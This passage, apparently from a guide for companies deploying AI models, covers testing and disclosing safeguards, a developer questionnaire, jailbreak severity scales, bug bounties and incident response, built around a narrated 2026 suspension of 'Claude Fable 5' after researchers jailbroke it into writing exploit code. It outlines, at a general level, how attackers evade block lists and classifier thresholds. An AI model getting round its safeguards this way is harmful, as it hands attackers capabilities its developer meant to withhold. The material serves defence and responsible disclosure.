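The third recommendation would help deployers most, because it would give them a verdict on the route they use instead of a single verdict on the model. The second matters because some jailbreaks damage a model's answers much more than others, as Anthropic's experiments with Claude Opus 4 showed. Two systems that are equally easy to bypass can therefore differ a lot in how much they then help the attacker.

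The fourth closes a loophole that arises because developers sort models into broad capability tiers and attach safeguards to each tier. A model that has only just entered a tier may therefore get the same protection as one that is about to leave it.

The first recommendation depends on good shared benchmarks, such as *BioTIER* (2026), a test of refusals for biological risks that appeared a month later. Such benchmarks make comparison much easier but have the usual limits of fixed tests, so GovAI's report pairs them with separate robustness results. A deployer should be wary of any developer that offers only the benchmarks.

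GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations mostly test safeguards built into the model and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines a framework that would cover all three and combine the results into "safeguard levels" for different kinds of attacker. Deployers could easily use these levels, but combining separate tests of each layer would overstate the protection of the whole system, as described earlier. The levels would be much more trustworthy if testers also attacked the whole system.

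### How much should stay secret

Developers have a good reason to withhold some details. Someone who knows every pattern on a block list can write a request that matches none of them, and someone who can see a classifier's score can adjust a prompt until the score drops below the threshold. A published jailbreak may work until the developer fixes it, which can take a long time. Even a table of results could show attackers which subject is least protected.

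Without details, though, nobody outside the company can check a claim. The company has an interest in a favourable result, and its customers suffer some of the harm if the result is wrong. Secrecy can also leave deployers uninformed without stopping a skilled outsider, as happened with the hidden concepts in Stable Diffusion's filter, which anyone could download and study. But a classifier on a developer's own servers is harder to reconstruct, particularly if the developer bans accounts that probe it.

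Protection against attackers doesn't explain all of the secrecy. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Epoch AI found that the methods and results of dangerous-capability tests are often very opaque, and considered it unlikely that concern about hazardous information is the whole reason. The point is probably even stronger for safeguards, because an attacker would gain very little from knowing how many hours a red team worked, what share of harmless questions a classifier blocked or who the outside tester was. Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers, the number of serious vulnerabilities in four versions and the hours it took to find some of them, and Claude Fable 5 still did well in FAR.AI's tests. One company's experience can't prove that publication is harmless, but it shows that a developer can publish this much and still have comparatively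 strong safeguards.

The obvious compromise is to publish results, give deployers further detail in confidence and let outside assessors see everything. Similar ideas have been around for a while. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers share some biosecurity information only with governments, such as methods for optimising a model for particular biological capabilities. For safeguards, the division could look like this:

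| Information | Public | Deployers, in confidence | Outside assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | Success rates, attacker effort and false refusals | The same by route, harm and language | Raw data and full transcripts |
| Layers | The general design | The exact list for their own account | Settings, code and access with safeguards removed |
| Known weaknesses | The type of harm and its severity | Which of their features are affected | Working examples |
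| Thresholds | How the developer chose them | Their effect on the deployer's traffic | Exact values |

The confidential tier is the least secure part of this arrangement. If 1,000 deployers receive a document and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. An attacker could also sign up as a customer. Developers should therefore share with ordinary deployers only what they could tolerate becoming public, which includes nearly everything a deployer needs. For example, a deployer needs to know that its Spanish-speaking users get weaker protection, but not which prompts demonstrated this.

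Outside assessment works as a check only if assessors have proper access and can speak freely. The EU's code has reasonably good terms for both. Developers that sign it must normally give enough independent evaluators free access to their most capable released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Evaluators can compare the two to see how much the safeguards contribute. Developers can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

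It is less clear who the assessors would be. ARI argues that there is no market for independent private assurance yet and that governments should provide it first. Until that changes, a developer may choose and pay its own assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. Such an assessment can still be somewhat useful to a deployer if the assessor publishes a short statement of what it tested, which version and route it used, how long it tested and what it found.

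Overall, the compromise is better than either extreme, and the EU already has most of it in place for the largest developers. The missing part is the middle tier, which is disclosure to the companies that deploy the model. Regulators receive a nearly complete report and the public may receive a summary, but deployers get only what Article 53 requires and whatever else the developer chooses to share.

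### A questionnaire for the developer

A deployer can send these questions before it signs a contract and again whenever it changes model or route. A large customer will get fuller answers than a small one, but even a small deployer in the EU can cite the duty to explain a model's limitations. Good answers contain dates, numbers and the name of the system tested, rather than general claims such as "We use industry-leading safeguards".

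*Please answer for [model and version], accessed through [API, cloud platform or download], with [our system prompt, filters and other settings].*

1. Which safeguards run on our traffic? Who can change or switch off each one, and what happens to a request if one is unavailable?
2. Which harms and languages does each safeguard cover? Which uses does your policy prohibit without any technical safeguard to stop them?
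3. When did you last test the complete system against attackers? How did that system differ from the one we will use?
4. For each harm tested, how many requests and attempts did the testers make, how skilled were they, how long did they work, and did they adapt to refusals?
5. How many attempts succeeded, how did you grade them, and how many of the same attacks succeeded with the safeguards switched off?
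6. What share of legitimate requests do the safeguards block, on what kind of traffic, and what does our application receive when that happens?
7. Which weaknesses do you know about and haven't fixed? If you can't describe one, which harm does it concern, how serious is it, and why are you withholding the details?
8. What have you changed in the model, classifiers or thresholds since those tests, and how much notice will you give us of future changes?
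9. Who outside your company has tested the safeguards, who paid them, what access did they have, and can we read their findings?
10. How do we report a failure, how quickly will you respond, and will you tell us about failures that other customers report?

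## Responding when a safeguard fails after release

Even if a developer answers all ten questions well, someone will eventually get past its safeguards. The response depends on how serious people judge the failure to be, and they may disagree. In June 2026, every user of Claude Fable 5, including deployers whose own products had no problem, lost access to the model for 19 days because of such a disagreement.

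### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5 for selected partners. Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Their report reached the US government. On 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export control directive, effective immediately, that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to the two models. Its other models stayed available.

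The government was concerned about national security, specifically the models' cybersecurity abilities, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. Little else about its reasoning is public. Anthropic says the letter contained no specifics and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Inquirer.net's *US Government orders Anthropic to shut down Fable and Mythos* notes that this export control covered the models themselves, whereas earlier ones had mostly covered chips and computing equipment.

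Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow, that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any jailbreak. It argued that if governments recalled models over findings like this, no leading developer could release anything new. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a transparent process set out in law.

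Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon. It also trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

The evidence mostly supports Anthropic's claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities, and even the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. But Anthropic ran that comparison itself and had an obvious interest in the result. It also called the work routine and defensive, which describes the search for vulnerabilities better than the exploit code. Anthropic's list of cyber tasks puts exploit development in a high-risk group that Fable 5's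 classifiers are supposed to block, so the jailbreak got past a rule Anthropic meant to enforce, even if the result added no danger.

A technique that produced something harmless in one test could still produce something worse in another, and a government that knew only of the demonstration might reasonably have worried about that. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Fable 5 withstood FAR.AI's later tests in July, which is reassuring. Still, cutting off every foreign user at once was a drastic response to evidence as thin as one demonstration.

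A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly says that Anthropic agreed to collaborate on future releases and to notify the government of malicious activity. OpenAI announced on 26 June that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Deployers now have to allow for a model arriving late or becoming unavailable for reasons that neither they nor the developer control.

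### Why the same bypass can be trivial or grave

Jailbreaks vary widely in severity. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only the probably harmless material in its safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. It classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

Software security has had a common scale for this sort of thing for about two decades, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). As Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic concluded from the June events that the AI industry lacked anything similar. Soon after Fable 5 returned, the company published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

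- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks the same technique works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little effort and skill someone who knows the technique needs to turn it into an attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The sum gives a provisional level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with each level meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous by itself, no fix is likely soon, or the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unfixed one.

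Capability gain depends on when the jailbreak happens. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been serious, but the same finding today would add no capability because every scanner detects the flaw.

This way of measuring makes sense for estimating extra harm, but it gives developers an excuse to leave a weakness alone when a competitor's model has it too. If they all did that, nobody would fix it. Anthropic did fix the June jailbreak despite arguing that it added nothing, so developers don't always use the excuse.

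In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed its own scale. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS and lists three criteria: capability gained, scope, and how easy the jailbreak is to deploy. These closely resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. Two invented cases show how much a jailbreak's rating depends on the way a scale combines these criteria.

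| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | A technique posted on a public forum works first time on almost any request, but the answers contain only what textbooks and weaker models already offer | A specialist spends weeks finding a technique that works one time in 30 on a few related tasks, but its output would speed up an expert attack on a power grid |
| Capability gained | 0 | 4 |
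| Scope | 4 | 1 |
| Ease of use | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 6 |

The scores, from 0 to 4, are also invented. Adding them up makes Case A worse, which can't be right. Anthropic's draft avoids this with a special rule that if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. But if reviewers decide that Case A helps attackers very slightly and give it a 1 for capability, its total becomes 9 and it moves from the bottom of the scale to well above Case B. Discoverability, Anthropic's fourth criterion, would widen the gap, because Case A's technique is public and Case B's is known to one specialist. Reviewers would then have to use their discretion to raise Case B. The total is a useful start to a discussion, but a deployer should ask for the separate scores as well.

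A deployer also needs a rating for its own product. Sexual content from the homework app would score nothing on a scale for cyberattacks, but it would be an emergency for the school. Even fraud is outside the scope of Anthropic's cyber classifiers. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in two software schemes besides CVSS. One of them, SSVC, has each organisation answer a series of questions to decide what to do, so two organisations can treat the same flaw differently. That is probably a better model for deployers than a single industry-wide number.

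### From a private report to a fix

Someone who finds a serious jailbreak should report it privately, because a public post lets others use it until the developer has a fix. The report should go to people who can act on it at any hour. Anthropic is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

The developer then tries to reproduce the failure, which can take many attempts. If a jailbreak works one time in 20, the team needs 59 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once, so three or four failed attempts are no reason to dismiss a report. The team also has to use the reporter's model version, access route and settings. A jailbreak that works through a cloud platform may fail in the developer's own app because the app has more safeguards.

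The developer then assesses severity, which determines how much disruption an interim block is worth. The quickest ways to block an attack are crude, such as adding a pattern to a block list, lowering a classifier threshold or switching off a feature. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to banking systems or power grids.

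Retraining the classifier is the more lasting fix, since it can be trained on variations of the technique as well as the original wording. It also needs new harmless examples, or it will block too much ordinary work, as Anthropic's June classifier did. Developers therefore have to retest it with the original attack, with new variations devised by people who know about the fix, and with legitimate requests. The figure of over 99% for the June classifier covers only the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't measure how long a skilled attacker would need to find another.

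Developers usually notify deployers last, which is too late for a serious failure. A short early warning that leaves out the technique but names the type of harm, the affected versions and the likely effect on legitimate requests would be very useful to deployers. A fuller notice can follow after the retest. Sending two notices also avoids a problem that the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) identifies in reports to governments, where deadlines that assume the developer has already found the root cause produce premature and unreliable reports.

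Other developers may need a warning too, since some jailbreaks work on several companies' models. The Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks and other vulnerabilities, and the Forum says this has led to concrete improvements. That list doesn't include xAI or deployers. The agreement also restricts how members may use the information. The permitted uses include strengthening incident response plans but don't explicitly include warning customers.

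### Bug bounties and protection for researchers

All of this assumes that someone reports the jailbreak. Many developers make that surprisingly hard, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any vulnerability programmes they have. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI evidence of a universal jailbreak, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

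Google's stated reason is that fixing such problems takes long-term work across disciplines, so it relies on feedback buttons in its products. The underlying weakness may take that long to fix, but a developer can often block a particular technique much sooner, as Anthropic did in June. A researcher also can't use a thumbs-down button to describe a method or find out whether anyone read the report.

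Bug bounties, which pay researchers for valid reports, can also restrict what those researchers disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic both require researchers to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement for bounties covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The case for secrecy is strong while a jailbreak still works but much weaker afterwards, and Anthropic's terms cover even resolved jailbreaks unless the company consents to disclosure. It is also unclear whether the agreements let a researcher warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

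Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which runs on the reporting platform HackerOne, is much more open. Anyone can take part without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they agree on the timing with Anthropic. But it doesn't pay participants, and Anthropic has written that without well-paid legitimate channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak instead, which is a good argument for paying them.

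Researchers also take a legal risk, because trying to get harmful output breaks most developers' usage policies. In ordinary software security, many companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who follow the rules of good-faith research. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that these promises may not cover jailbreaks, because companies often exclude jailbreaks from their standard security programmes. A developer may prefer not to hear about a flaw, because a written report could later help someone prove negligence.

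They propose an independent clearing house that would take reports all year, rate them on a common scale, alert every affected developer at once and allow publication after a limited period. CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute, has done something similar for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's process. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he isn't a neutral observer, but the proposal seems sound. Its main risk is that a central store of working jailbreaks would be a prime target for theft.

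Outside reports are needed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks, although FAR.AI had found no universal jailbreak for that model using its own prewritten attacks.

A deployer can publish a reporting address and its own safe harbour, but it can only promise not to enforce its own terms. Someone who tests the homework app could still break the developer's policy, so the deployer should ask the developer to make the same promise.

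### Finding and stopping the people who used it

Even after blocking a technique, a developer has to search its logs to find out who has already used it. Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days, though that may not be long enough. If misuse starts on 1 March and the developer learns of it on 15 April, the logs go back only to 16 March and don't cover the first third of that period. If a customer has no data retention, the developer has no logs to search.

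A match from a search for a known technique is much better evidence than a general classifier's flag. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, fewer than 2% of flags were correct. Suppose 20 exchanges used a particular jailbreak, and a search for its distinctive features finds 15 of them plus five innocent ones. Then 75% of the matches are correct, which is enough to justify having a person read all of them. But a quarter of automatic bans would hit innocent users, and some of the correct matches may come from authorised testers.

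Treating suspicious accounts more strictly, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Astra, does less damage than banning them if the suspicion is wrong. A ban is appropriate for clear and serious misuse, though a determined person may come back under another name.

Responding to misuse is harder when it comes through a deployer's app, because the developer may see only the deployer's account. If the deployer is a school, one abusive student could put everyone's access at risk. Sending the developer a scrambled ID for each user lets both organizations trace the problem to one person. Deployers can also monitor their users themselves, which the Frontier Model Forum (2025) suggests may be relevant to companies configuring their own systems. Deployers know things the developer doesn't, such as whether an account belongs to a chemistry teacher. They should also tell users what they log, and ask the developer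 what it passes on to governments.

### What a deployer should prepare

The June directive arrived late on a Friday afternoon and left deployers no time to plan. The Frontier Model Forum advises deployers to write response plans, test how problems get escalated and establish outside contacts before they are needed. For a small deployer, this can mean a two-page plan and an hour's practice every few months, as long as someone has the authority to act at a weekend.

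For each exchange, the deployer should log the time, the prompt, the answer, the user's ID, the model version, the system prompt and the filter results. Without the version and settings, the developer may be unable to reproduce a failure. The deployer should limit who can read the logs, since they may contain private conversations and dangerous answers, and set a date for deleting them. It also needs a way to suspend deletion during an investigation.

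The deployer should have a named security contact at the developer and a secure way to send evidence, because a general support form is a poor place for a report about a chemical weapon. The deployer should also find out what response to expect outside office hours.

**A fallback model.** In June, deployers could have switched from Fable 5 to another Claude model, because the order covered only two models. That wouldn't help if all of a developer's models became unavailable, so a critical product needs a fallback from a second developer or one running on the deployer's own servers. The deployer should test the fallback with the same harmful and harmless requests as the main model. Otherwise, it could rush to a model with much weaker safeguards during an outage.

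**Contract terms.** The contract should specify what counts as a failure, how soon each side must tell the other, who preserves the evidence, and how refunds work for long suspensions. It can require the developer to tell customers about a government order as soon as the law allows, though no contract can guarantee advance notice of an order that takes effect at once. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guidance, adds that developers and their customers should consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Most deployers would be wise to get legal advice before collecting nationality data, since doing so creates privacy and discrimination risks.

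**Criteria for switching a feature off.** People make worse decisions under pressure, and the person on duty may hesitate to take down a popular feature. It helps to agree on the triggers in advance. For the homework app, they might look like this:

| What the deployer knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| One bad answer that nobody can reproduce | Keeps the feature on, reads similar exchanges and reports the answer to the developer |
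| A repeatable way to get mild abuse | Adds a temporary filter and keeps the feature on |
| A repeatable way to get sexual content | Switches the feature off at once |
| A severe jailbreak for weapons, reported by the developer | Blocks advanced chemistry or moves it to a fallback model, and keeps other subjects running |
| A filter that has stopped working | Pauses free-form answers until the filter works again |

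The plan also needs a test that the feature must pass before it is switched back on. For sexual content, the deployer might require that 300 varied attempts to elicit it all fail, which would put the success rate of such attempts below about 1%. The deployer might also require that ordinary questions about biology and health still get answers. If students could keep trying all term, even 1% may be too high, in which case the feature should stay off until a stronger safeguard is in place.
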